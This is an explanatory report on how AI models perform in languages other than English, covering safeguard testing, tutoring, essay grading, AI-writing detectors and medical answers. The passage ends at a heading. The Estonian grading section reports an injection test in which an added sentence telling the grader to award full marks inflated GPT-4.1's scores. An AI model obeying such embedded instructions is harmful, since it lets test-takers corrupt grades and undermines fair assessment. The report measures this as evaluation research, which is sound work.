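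One reason is a shortage of qualified people. Writing and grading a biology test in Korean, for example, takes someone who is fluent in Korean and an expert in biology. Suitable test material is also scarce. The questions can contain dangerous information, so every translator or translation service that handles them adds to the risk of a leak, and export controls may restrict who can see them.

Testing safeguards in other languages would take more than translating the English tests. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines a request. Capability tests measure how much the model could help if it complied, so evaluators need to know what a person could already find by searching the web in the same language. English-only tests may understate what a model can do with technical knowledge that is mainly available in other languages. The same answer could also be more dangerous in a country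 with weak controls on biological materials.

The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that a failure outside English could come from the model, the separate filters around it, or both. In its briefing, the Forum recommends testing the model and the filters separately so that developers know which to fix. It proposes full tests for priority languages, basic tests for others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages, but does not say there how many languages its member companies currently test.

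## How well do AI tutors teach in languages other than English?

AI tutors probably teach worse in some languages than in English, but most of the evidence comes from simulations. In 2025 tests where one model taught another, most tutors did best in English, and several failed badly in Czech and Telugu. Real pupils learned more with AI tutoring in trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, but those lessons were largely in English and neither trial compared languages.

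### What a tutor has to do

Suppose a film starts at 8.50pm and lasts 2 hours and 52 minutes, and a pupil says it ends at 11.02pm. The pupil has added 8.50 and 2.52 as if they were decimals. A tutor has to recognise this misconception, choose feedback that addresses it (an hour has 60 minutes, not 100) and guide the pupil to 11.42pm without revealing the answer.

A chatbot that can solve a problem may still teach it badly. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the pupil the full answer. They also cite a test in which teaching skill did not rise with problem-solving skill. Leading models' high maths scores in Southeast Asian languages therefore don't show that they can tutor in those languages.

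Pupils may not learn from work that a chatbot does for them, so it matters whether an AI tutor gives the answer away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some of 211 American undergraduates access to AI while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. Students who mainly asked it for explanations still scored above the control group on a test a week later. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays, but had no advantage when they later wrote without it. The students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

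### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

Gupta and colleagues tested six models on four teaching tasks in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The film question is one of their examples.

In the first task, the model reads a maths question and a pupil's wrong answer, then picks the misconception behind it from four options. In the second, it picks the comment that fits the wrong answer, also from four options. In the third, it talks with a weaker model that plays a pupil who believes a wrong solution. In the fourth, it gives each of two translations of an English sentence a mark out of 5. One translation contains a random wrong word and should get the lower mark.

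The score for the conversation penalises tutors that give the answer away:

tutoring score = 2 × S × (S − T) / [S + (S − T)]

S is the percentage of conversations in which the pupil reaches the right answer, and T is the percentage in which the tutor reveals it first. In Czech, GPT-4o's pupil reached the right answer in 65.5% of conversations, but the tutor revealed it first in 32.5%, so GPT-4o scored about 44. In English, the figures were 96.0% and 2.5%, for a score of about 95.

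Across the first three tasks, the models averaged 70.9% in English, 67.8% in Ukrainian, 67.4% in Arabic, 66.2% in Farsi, 63.1% in Hindi, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu. These averages seem to include runs with translated instructions. The table gives the six models' average score on each task, using only runs with English instructions.

| Language | Finding the misconception | Choosing feedback | Tutoring conversation |
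|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5 | 41.3 | 80.7 |
| Arabic | 92.2 | 34.9 | 75.4 |
| Ukrainian | 94.4 | 35.8 | 75.0 |
| Hindi | 92.4 | 35.5 | 73.6 |
| Farsi | 92.4 | 34.4 | 69.4 |
| Telugu | 89.9 | 31.2 | 36.6 |
| Czech | 94.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 |

Czech had the best scores outside English on the first two tasks and the worst on the third. Script and distance from the West can't explain the third result on their own, since Czech is a European language written in Latin letters and still scored below Arabic. A shortage of text is also an unlikely explanation, because Czech has far more text online than Telugu, which scored higher.

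Gupta and colleagues read the Czech conversations and found that the speakers switched between formal and informal language so often that it was distracting. They also suspect that the kind of Czech teachers use in class is rare online. If so, even a language with plenty of text on the web can have little of the kind a tutor needs.

The simulated pupil could be part of the problem, since it was played by a weaker model that also had to converse in Czech. But every tutor taught the same pupil, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 70.2 in Czech while Mistral Large scored 2.9, so the pupil alone doesn't explain Mistral's low score. Mistral's pupil reached the right answer about half the time, almost always after Mistral had revealed it. In Telugu, no model scored above 58.9, so a weak pupil may have lowered all their scores.

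Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed almost equally across languages, but only because it tutored badly in all of them. It gave the answer away in 84% of English conversations and scored 22.1 in English and 28.7 in Farsi.

All six models marked translations with at least 96% accuracy in Arabic, Ukrainian and Czech. In Telugu, Claude got 81.0% and GPT-4o 77.2%, but Llama 3.1 405B got 33.7% and Command-A 25.2%, both below the roughly 40% expected from random marking. The weaker models probably gave both translations the same mark too often.

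### How far to trust the scores

Microsoft's software translated the questions for the first two tasks, and Gupta and colleagues found the translations harder to follow than the English. Some of the gap in those tasks may therefore come from the test, as it did with agents. Translated questions can't explain the drop in Czech tutoring, because the researchers left the tutoring problems in English and started each conversation in the target language. That made the task less realistic, since a Czech pupil would normally have the problem in Czech.

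Scores for choosing feedback were low even in English, partly because the models often picked the most informative comment, which was the one written for the correct answer. The answer key may also contain errors. In one published example, six pencils cost £1.50 and a pupil says that three cost 25p, which is the price of one. One of the four comments points this out, but the paper marks a different comment, about a mistake in halving £1.50, as correct.

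The language of the instructions made a large difference for some models. Mistral found the right misconception in Telugu 89.7% of the time with English instructions and 35.5% with Telugu ones. On average, models scored 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with machine-translated ones, though a native speaker might have written better instructions. Developers can keep these instructions in English because pupils never have to read them.

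All six models are now old, and their successors may tutor better. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to grade newer models on recognizing a mistake, locating it, giving guidance and suggesting a next step. The average scores, which don't compare languages, ranged from 74.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

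A comparison of written explanations also found that the gap depends on the model. In *Investigating Bias*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) had three models write explanations in English, German and Arabic for 628 exercises based on the German school curriculum. Model judges then ranked the three explanations of each exercise. For GPT-4o-mini, English came first 493 times, German 76 times and Arabic 38 times. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, English came first 233 times, German 184 times and Arabic 206 times.

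The judges may simply prefer English, but that wouldn't explain why the two models differ so much, because two of the three judges were the same for both. The judges also ranked the three explanations only against each other, so a pupil might still learn well from the one in third place.

### Should hints be in English?

Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, tested 352 combinations of language, tutor, pupil and type of hint. Their 11 languages included Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, which they class as low-resource. A small model tried 250 school maths problems in each language. When it got one wrong, a tutor model saw the attempt and the correct solution, wrote a hint, and the pupil tried again. The researchers measured the relative gain:

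gain = (accuracy after the hint − accuracy before) / accuracy before × 100%

The table gives average gains with the larger tutor, Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns differ in the language of the pupil's own instructions.

| Hint | High-resource languages, pupil instructed in own language | Low-resource languages, pupil instructed in own language | Low-resource languages, pupil instructed in English |
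|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 7.65 | 19.85 | 40.50 |
| In English, then machine-translated | 7.25 | 11.75 | 11.05 |
| In the pupil's language, tutor instructed in English | 6.55 | 11.50 | 28.25 |
| In the pupil's language, tutor instructed in that language | 7.45 | 17.70 | 12.25 |

English hints did best in all three columns. That result is useful for pupils who read English well, but a child who reads only Telugu can't use an English hint. For that child, we should compare the other three rows, and the middle column is the closest match. In that column, a tutor that received its instructions in the pupil's language and replied in it came within about two points of English hints. Translating an English hint produced a much smaller gain.

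But that advantage isn't reliable. When the pupil's instructions were in English, hints in the pupil's language worked much better if the tutor's instructions were in English too, so a developer would have to test both methods in the language concerned.

The large gains in low-resource languages are also less impressive than they look, because they are relative to low starting scores. A pupil model that improves from 4% to 6% has a relative gain of 50%, while one that improves from 60% to 66% gains only 10%. Mistral-7B, one of the two pupil models, was so poor at Telugu that even five hints in Telugu didn't help it. The pupil models had also learned far more from English than most Telugu-speaking children have, so their better results with English hints are weak evidence about children.

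Tutors sometimes leaked the answer in a hint, which raises the gain without teaching anything. The smaller tutor, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked answers in up to 8.3% of low-resource cases and 1.4% of high-resource ones. The larger tutor never exceeded 2.2%, so leaks can't explain much of its results.

### Trials with pupils

Most research on AI tutors doesn't measure learning. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 34 measured a later outcome, such as whether the learner did better on a task. A judge can rate an explanation highly even when it leaves a pupil confused.

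Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that measured learning. It involved 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in late 2025. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils shared a device in pairs. Another Gemini model classified 76% of the tutor's messages as asking guiding questions and 2% as giving direct solutions.

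Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google ran the trial with a partner, Fab AI, but an outside organisation set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

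Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The comparison uses progress in low- and middle-income countries, where pupils' test scores usually rise slowly, so it makes a moderate gain sound very large.

Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 standard deviations from using Gemini, but grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with it than without it (−0.08). Pupils who started out stronger in maths benefited more.

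Language seems to have been an obstacle in the classroom. Eleven of the 16 to 20 teachers in the focus groups described pupils' difficulties with reading and writing. Some pupils misspelled questions or wrote English that Gemini misinterpreted, and others couldn't follow its long replies. When Gemini replied to a correct answer with "Exactly!", some pupils asked what the word meant.

Even so, the benefit didn't measurably depend on how well pupils read English at the start. Pair work may have helped, as nine teachers said they put stronger pupils with weaker ones. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Google didn't report results by home language, so the trial can't show whether some language groups gained less.

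One teacher said Gemini offered to switch to Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, and then taught the laws of indices in it, but nobody measured whether the pupils learned more.

In a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, secondary pupils attended after-school sessions twice a week for six weeks. A teacher introduced a topic from the English curriculum, and pupils then worked on it with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They gained 0.23 standard deviations in English compared with pupils who weren't in the programme. This is good evidence that AI can help pupils in Nigeria learn English, but the trial didn't test whether it can teach them other subjects in their own languages, such as science in Hausa.

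Contractor and Reyes also cite trials of AI tools in maths classes at Turkish high schools and among college students in China. Each trial took place in a single country, so they can't separate the effect of language from differences in schools, pupils and lessons either. A direct experiment would randomly assign pupils to a tutor in their home language or the same tutor in English, then give both groups the same test in a language they understand.

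### The languages children speak at home

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review, counted 52 studies of school-age education that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in its previous edition. In that previous edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reported that research had barely examined whether AI widens or narrows gaps between pupils.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) trained two open-weight models on about 79,000 artificial tutoring conversations covering ten African languages, but the resulting tutors are for English speakers learning those languages. The researchers plan to produce teaching material in the languages themselves.

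In Ghana, pupils practise fractions and probability over WhatsApp with a maths tutor called Rori. Edwards (2025) reports in *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* that poor support for local languages limits what AI can do in classrooms like these. A tutor may not always be the most useful tool. In *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms?*, the research organisation IDinsight was most convinced by tools that help the teacher, for instance by translating a term or playing the sound of a letter in a national language.

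A trial in Tanzania may provide some of the missing evidence. According to J-PAL's *Accelerating Foundational Literacy and Numeracy through Artificial Intelligence in Tanzania*, researchers will test SmartClass, an AI learning platform, with pupils in the first three years of about 30 public primary schools. The schools teach mainly in Swahili and the pupils are only beginning to read, so tutoring them in English would make little sense.

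## Do automated graders and AI detectors treat non-native writers fairly?

Automated graders and AI detectors do not reliably treat non-native writers fairly. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, one automated grader scored those by German and French speakers higher than those by Japanese and Korean speakers, although real differences in quality probably explain some of the gap. In 2023, AI detectors wrongly flagged most of a small set of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written. Some newer commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes, but there is little evidence on whether those mistakes affect speakers of some first languages more than others.

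### Essays by speakers of 11 languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma-3-27B trained on 480 essays that people had already marked. The model scored 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007 for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. The essays covered eight topics, none of which appeared in the training essays.

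At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5, but the public collection gives only a low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5) band. Gemma's score fell in the same band as the human raters' score for 77.8% of essays, and its accuracy barely varied by topic. It was off by two bands on only two essays, both of which break off mid-sentence in the collection.

Within each band, however, scores differed by first language. The offset in the table shows how many standard deviations a group's scores were from the average for essays in the same band.

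| First language | Offset within bands | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Share of those that Gemma also put there | Essays in Gemma's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% | 85.6% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% | 79.3% | 23 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% | 79.8% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% | 75.1% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% | 74.4% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% | 70.6% | 5 |
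| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% | 68.6% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% | 57.5% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% | 51.6% | 50 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% | 57.7% | 56 |

Gemma marked down almost half of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers, but only about one in seven of those by German speakers. It moved 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of the four European languages to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of the three East Asian languages.

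The pattern only loosely fits Gayed's description of a gap between European and East Asian languages. Hindi speakers had the third-highest offset, Italian speakers were at the average, and Arabic speakers scored about as low as Chinese speakers. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the pattern either. Spanish and Korean speakers had written similar numbers of training essays but had opposite offsets, and Chinese speakers had written the most despite their low scores.

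### How much could real quality explain?

Each band covers a range of quality, so if most German speakers' high-band essays deserved a 5 and most Japanese speakers' deserved a 4, an accurate grader would score the German speakers higher. The table gives this explanation some support, because groups with more essays in the high band also had higher offsets (rank correlation 0.96), as we would expect if the stronger groups were also stronger within each band.

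But quality differences within the bands probably don't account for the whole gap. Suppose the human scores in each regional group followed a bell curve that matched the group's shares of low, medium and high essays. The European-language essays would then average about 0.01 points more than the East Asian ones in the low band, 0.08 in the medium band and 0.15 in the high band. The actual gaps in Gemma's scores were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points.

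That estimate treats the human bands as exact, which makes the unexplained part look too large. Raters make mistakes, and in a group with few weak writers, a larger share of the low-band essays will be decent ones that a rater marked too harshly. A good grader would score those essays higher. Researchers would need the raters' original scores or a second round of human marking to settle the question.

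The pattern may not be limited to Gemma. Gayed cites an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave higher scores than human raters did to all four groups tested, with the largest gap for German speakers.

### Too few strong answers to learn from

An automated grader may also undervalue good answers in learners' English because its training data contains so few of them. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers from California's science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, which human raters mark 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers. On a typical question, fewer than 4% of the learners' answers earned a 2.

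The researchers trained a small language model on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions, then compared its marks with human ones:

added gap = (top-mark rate of other pupils − top-mark rate of English learners, model's marks) − (the same difference, human marks)

The model slightly widened the gap between learners and other pupils that was already present in the human marks. It added 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, which was 3.4% to 9.0% of the existing gap. For example, the added gap would be 1 percentage point if human raters gave the top mark to 30% of other pupils and 10% of learners, and the model gave it to 30.5% and 9.5%.

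Some of this could again reflect the real quality of the answers, since a model is most likely to mark down an answer that only just earned a 2. But the shortage of examples also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite strong answers by other pupils in the style of English learners, and put 20 of these in the training set for each question. The added gap shrank on four of the five questions, with almost no change in overall accuracy. They had deliberately kept only 1% of the available training answers, so a testing agency that used all its data might have started with a smaller problem.

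*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias related to test-takers' language in the automated scoring of a French proficiency test. It did find a small bias among essays on which the human raters disagreed.

### A national exam in Estonian

Estonian has about 900,000 native speakers, so commercial grading software for it is scarce. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues tested general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google instead. They used 1,545 essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's digital exams for grades 9 and 12. Two people had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria. The models received the official marking guide and graded one criterion at a time. Grading all 781 grade 9 essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

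In grade 9, the most accurate model's totals were 2.7 points away from the human average, and between 46% and 68% of each model's totals fell within the human range. In grade 12, only 36% to 55% did, and GPT-4.1's totals were 4.7 points too high on average. The paper therefore overstates its results in concluding that the models always stayed within the human range. The range is also lenient, because it runs from the sum of the lower marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher marks, which can be wider than the difference between the two human graders' totals.

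Human marking of these exams isn't very consistent either. In the real 2024 grade 12 exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third assessor because the first two disagreed so much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher mark. Karjus and colleagues suggest replacing one of the two assessors with a model and having a person resolve large disagreements. Their results also support keeping people involved, because GPT-4.1 raised its totals by an average of 6.4 points when they added a sentence to 100 essays telling the grader to award full marks.

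The trial suggests that machine-assisted grading is workable in a small language, but it doesn't test fairness to non-native writers, because Karjus and colleagues didn't compare scores by first language. An exam board could correct GPT-4.1's inflated scores by lowering every total, but that wouldn't make the grading fair if the model inflated native speakers' scores more than those of pupils who speak another language at home.

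### From predictable wording to a verdict

AI detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Many of them exploit the fact that language models tend to choose likely words. The detector runs the text through a language model of its own, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. It then calculates how surprising the text is on average:

average surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

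Here p₁ is the probability of the first token and N is the number of tokens. For a text of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the average surprise is 0.63. For one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2, it is 2.7. Researchers often convert the average surprise into *perplexity* by raising e to its power, which gives about 1.9 for the first text and 15 for the second. A simple detector labels a text as AI-written if its perplexity is below a fixed threshold.

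Some AI detectors look for predictable text, and people writing in a second language can seem predictable because they often use common words and familiar sentence patterns. Other detectors compare the predictions of two language models, or learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. The results of all these methods are hard to dispute because, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, plagiarism software can show the source that a student copied, but an AI detector can't provide such evidence.

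### The 2023 test and its sequel

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), who tested seven AI detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans' essays. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

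Word choice was part of the cause. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, false positives fell sharply when ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding vocabulary, so a student could use AI to avoid a false accusation. False positives rose when ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays.

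Al Ali and colleagues used a newer language model to measure the average surprise of the same essays. The Chinese students' essays averaged 2.50 and the Americans' averaged 2.99, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.44. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a detector that flagged every essay below 2.3 would flag about 30% of the Chinese students' essays and 6% of the Americans'. As with face matching, a single threshold can produce very different false positive rates for two groups.

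The two groups in this comparison differed in age, topic and type of task as well as first language, and 91 essays is a small sample. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, responded that its own detector had a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it suggests. Weaker test essays are often shorter than that. The median low-band essay in Gayed's collection had 201 words.

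Al Ali and colleagues also ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on these essays and on Czech ones by native and non-native speakers.

| Essays | Average surprise | Plagramme's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese students | 2.50 | 23.1% |
| English, American pupils | 2.99 | 0.0% |
| Czech, non-native speakers | 3.48 | 2.0% |
| Czech, native pupils | 3.19 | 1.0% |
| Czech, advanced non-native speakers | 2.97 | 0.0% |
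| Czech, native pupils aged 16 to 18 | 2.85 | 3.5% |

Plagramme's false-positive rate of 23.1% is much better than the 48% of the best detector in 2023, but Plagramme still wrongly flagged 21 of 91 writers. Its scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the English essays were, so something else must have caused the errors.

In Czech, the non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. The differences in Plagramme's Czech error rates could be due to chance, because the samples had at most 100 essays and the two advanced groups had only 29 each.

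A detector can have similar error rates for native and non-native writers and still be unusable. The researchers' own Czech detector showed no consistent bias against non-native speakers, but it wrongly flagged 76% of the advanced non-native essays and 66% of the comparable native ones.

### Thirteen detectors, one set of manuscripts

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test in *Style as a Confound*, using documents that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company. The full collection has 135,389 documents, each in its original form and as edited by a native speaker. Slightly more than half came through the company's academic service, and 38% were admissions documents. To measure false positives, they used documents from 2018 to 2022, before people could have written them with ChatGPT. The table shows eight of the 13 detectors.

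| Detector | Method | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of words | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | Predictability of words | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Trained on examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained on examples | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language model's probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Language model's probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
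| MAGE | Trained on examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The paper also gives a second set of figures for the same period. Some of them differ, such as RADAR's rate for the original documents, which is 75.8% in the second set, but the overall spread is the same.

The rates near 100% reveal more about the threshold than about non-native writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as AI-written, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. For log-likelihood, the conversion was

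AI score = σ[2 × (5 − average surprise)]

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A text counts as human only if its average surprise is above 5. The American eighth-graders' average of 2.99 would convert to an AI score of 0.98. Different language models give somewhat different values, so this is a rough comparison, but at that threshold the detector would probably flag almost everyone, native speakers included.

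A false positive rate of zero can also mislead. The study included no AI-written texts, so it can't show whether Binoculars distinguishes human from AI writing or labels almost everything human.

The effect of editing is stronger evidence, because the author and content stay the same. Editing made false positives more common with LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT but less than half as common with MAGE. Heavier editing tended to shift scores more, although the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation. Paying for help with English could therefore make a researcher more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector a journal or university uses.

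Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so their results don't show whether non-native writers fare worse. They tested only publicly available detectors, not the commercial ones that universities buy. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat professionally edited writing.

### Commercial detectors and admissions essays

Two commercial detectors did far better on application essays for a master's programme in public policy at an American university. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, most with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so they assumed that people had written all the essays in the first three rounds.

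In those rounds, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. These rates count only essays labelled as AI-written, and for GPTZero only those labelled with high confidence. Both products also have a "mixed" label for texts they classify as partly AI-written. If a university also treated that label as proof of cheating, Pangram's false positive rate would rise to 6–12% of applicants, depending on the year.

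Isley and colleagues don't report errors by first language. They say in a footnote that they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who took an English test, but they give no figures. The data could hardly support a comparison by first language. Over all six years, 1,580 applicants submitted English test scores. If half of them applied in the first three rounds, an error rate of 0.8% would be about six people, spread over many first languages. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

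By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. It rarely flagged either group's essays before ChatGPT, so most of that difference probably reflects AI use rather than bias in the detector.

### What a 1% error rate means

Even a small error rate affects many students at a large university. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1% when it launched its detector in April 2023. In Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university applied that rate to the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022:

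75,000 × 0.01 = 750 papers

This calculation was hypothetical, since the detector didn't exist in 2022. Vanderbilt turned the detector off, citing the risk of false accusations, the reported bias against non-native writers and Turnitin's refusal to explain in detail how the software worked. Baylor University let its access lapse at the end of 2023 because of doubts about accuracy (*Turnitin AI Expiration*).

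The false positive rate could also average 1% but differ widely between groups. If non-native speakers wrote a fifth of the papers and had a rate of 3%, while everyone else had a rate of 0.5%, non-native speakers would receive 450 of the 750 false flags.

The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. If each paper had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, a student who handed in 40 papers would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At 3% per paper, the chance would be 70%. The errors probably cluster, because a student whose style triggers the detector once may well trigger it again. Fewer students would then face an accusation, though some would face several.

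A detector's flags are more reliable when more students submit AI-written work. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a survey in which the share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into their assignments rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those were the shares of AI-written papers, and a detector caught 80% of them with a 1% false positive rate, about 29% of its flags would have been wrong in 2024 and 8% in 2026, but it would have flagged almost as many innocent students.

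Do, who runs an education technology company, also mentions a study in which a detector wrongly flagged none of 160 genuine assignments. That is encouraging, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.8% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would flag 1,350 of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers.

Turning off a detector doesn't stop people from suspecting AI. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied didn't use one to screen applications. Five of its admissions staff judged essays for the study and gave lower ratings to those they thought were AI-written. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero had flagged them. Staff were better than chance at recognising AI writing but much less accurate than commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues don't report whether the staff were more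 likely to suspect non-native writers.

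## What happens when public services rely on these systems?

Some errors affect the people who depend on these services. US authorities have refused asylum claims, and police have made an arrest, after software mistranslated what someone had said or written. Nobody knows how often this happens, but hospital tests and an audit of chatbots' answers about voting found error rates that varied by system as well as by language.

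No single kind of evidence traces an error all the way to its consequences. A controlled test can show that a model answers medical questions worse in Zulu than in English, but no patient acts on the answers. An audit of a product in everyday use shows what output people would probably have received, but not what they did next. A reported case can show that a mistranslation changed a decision. Error rates can't be calculated from such cases, because people rarely report translations that worked.

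### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed*, the medical test that also counted refusals, has 1,000 questions in each of nine languages. Software translated the questions from English, and two medical experts checked every translation and corrected it where necessary. In each language, 300 are multiple-choice exam questions, 300 are about how two medical statements relate, and 400 need a written answer.

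On the first two kinds, the five commercial models were the most accurate of the 14 tested, and their scores fell the least in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. They averaged 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in those three languages than in the six better-resourced ones, which include English. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, dropped 21.7 points, and three models with extra medical training dropped between 13.6 and 20.8.

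Grouping Thai, Swahili and Zulu together hides large differences in the results. The models' average score was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same drop as in Japanese or Chinese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The table covers only the exam questions and shows the percentage that seven of the models answered correctly, averaged from their published scores on four sets of exams.

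| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.3 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 83.3 | 83.0 | 66.3 | 27.7 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 80.0 | 70.0 | 59.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.0 | 71.3 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 58.3 | 46.3 |

Qwen3 leads Gemma by 16 points in English, but Gemma leads by almost 19 in Zulu. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training, beats the original by about 13 points in English and trails it by about as much in Zulu. Two-thirds of the Zulu deficit comes from one of the four exams, so medical training may not have made the model worse at Zulu in general.

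The choice of model matters far more in Zulu than in English. The middle half of the 14 models' scores spanned 8.5 points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu.

Wrong medical knowledge alone can't explain some of the lowest scores. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B got 1.3% on one of the Zulu exams, far below chance. It probably failed to name an option within the 32 tokens allowed.

The experts' corrections to the translations also changed the scores in either direction, by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. The shifts are about as large as the commercial models' gaps, so the exact size of those gaps is uncertain. The shifts are much too small to explain a loss of 21.7 points.

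The written answers are closer to what a patient would want, and half the questions came from messages the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Ten models answered them, and a model judge scored each answer out of 5. The share scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Medical terms were the most common problem, affecting 64.2% of the Zulu answers, while 22.5% scored low for safety. GPT-5.4 scored about the same in the lower-resource languages (4.35) as in the others (4.31).

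These scores need more caution than the exam results because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned them, and medical experts checked its marks only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement was good in Thai (0.77, where 1 is perfect) but very poor in Japanese (0.11), so its accuracy in unchecked languages such as Zulu is unknown.

### Instructions to take home

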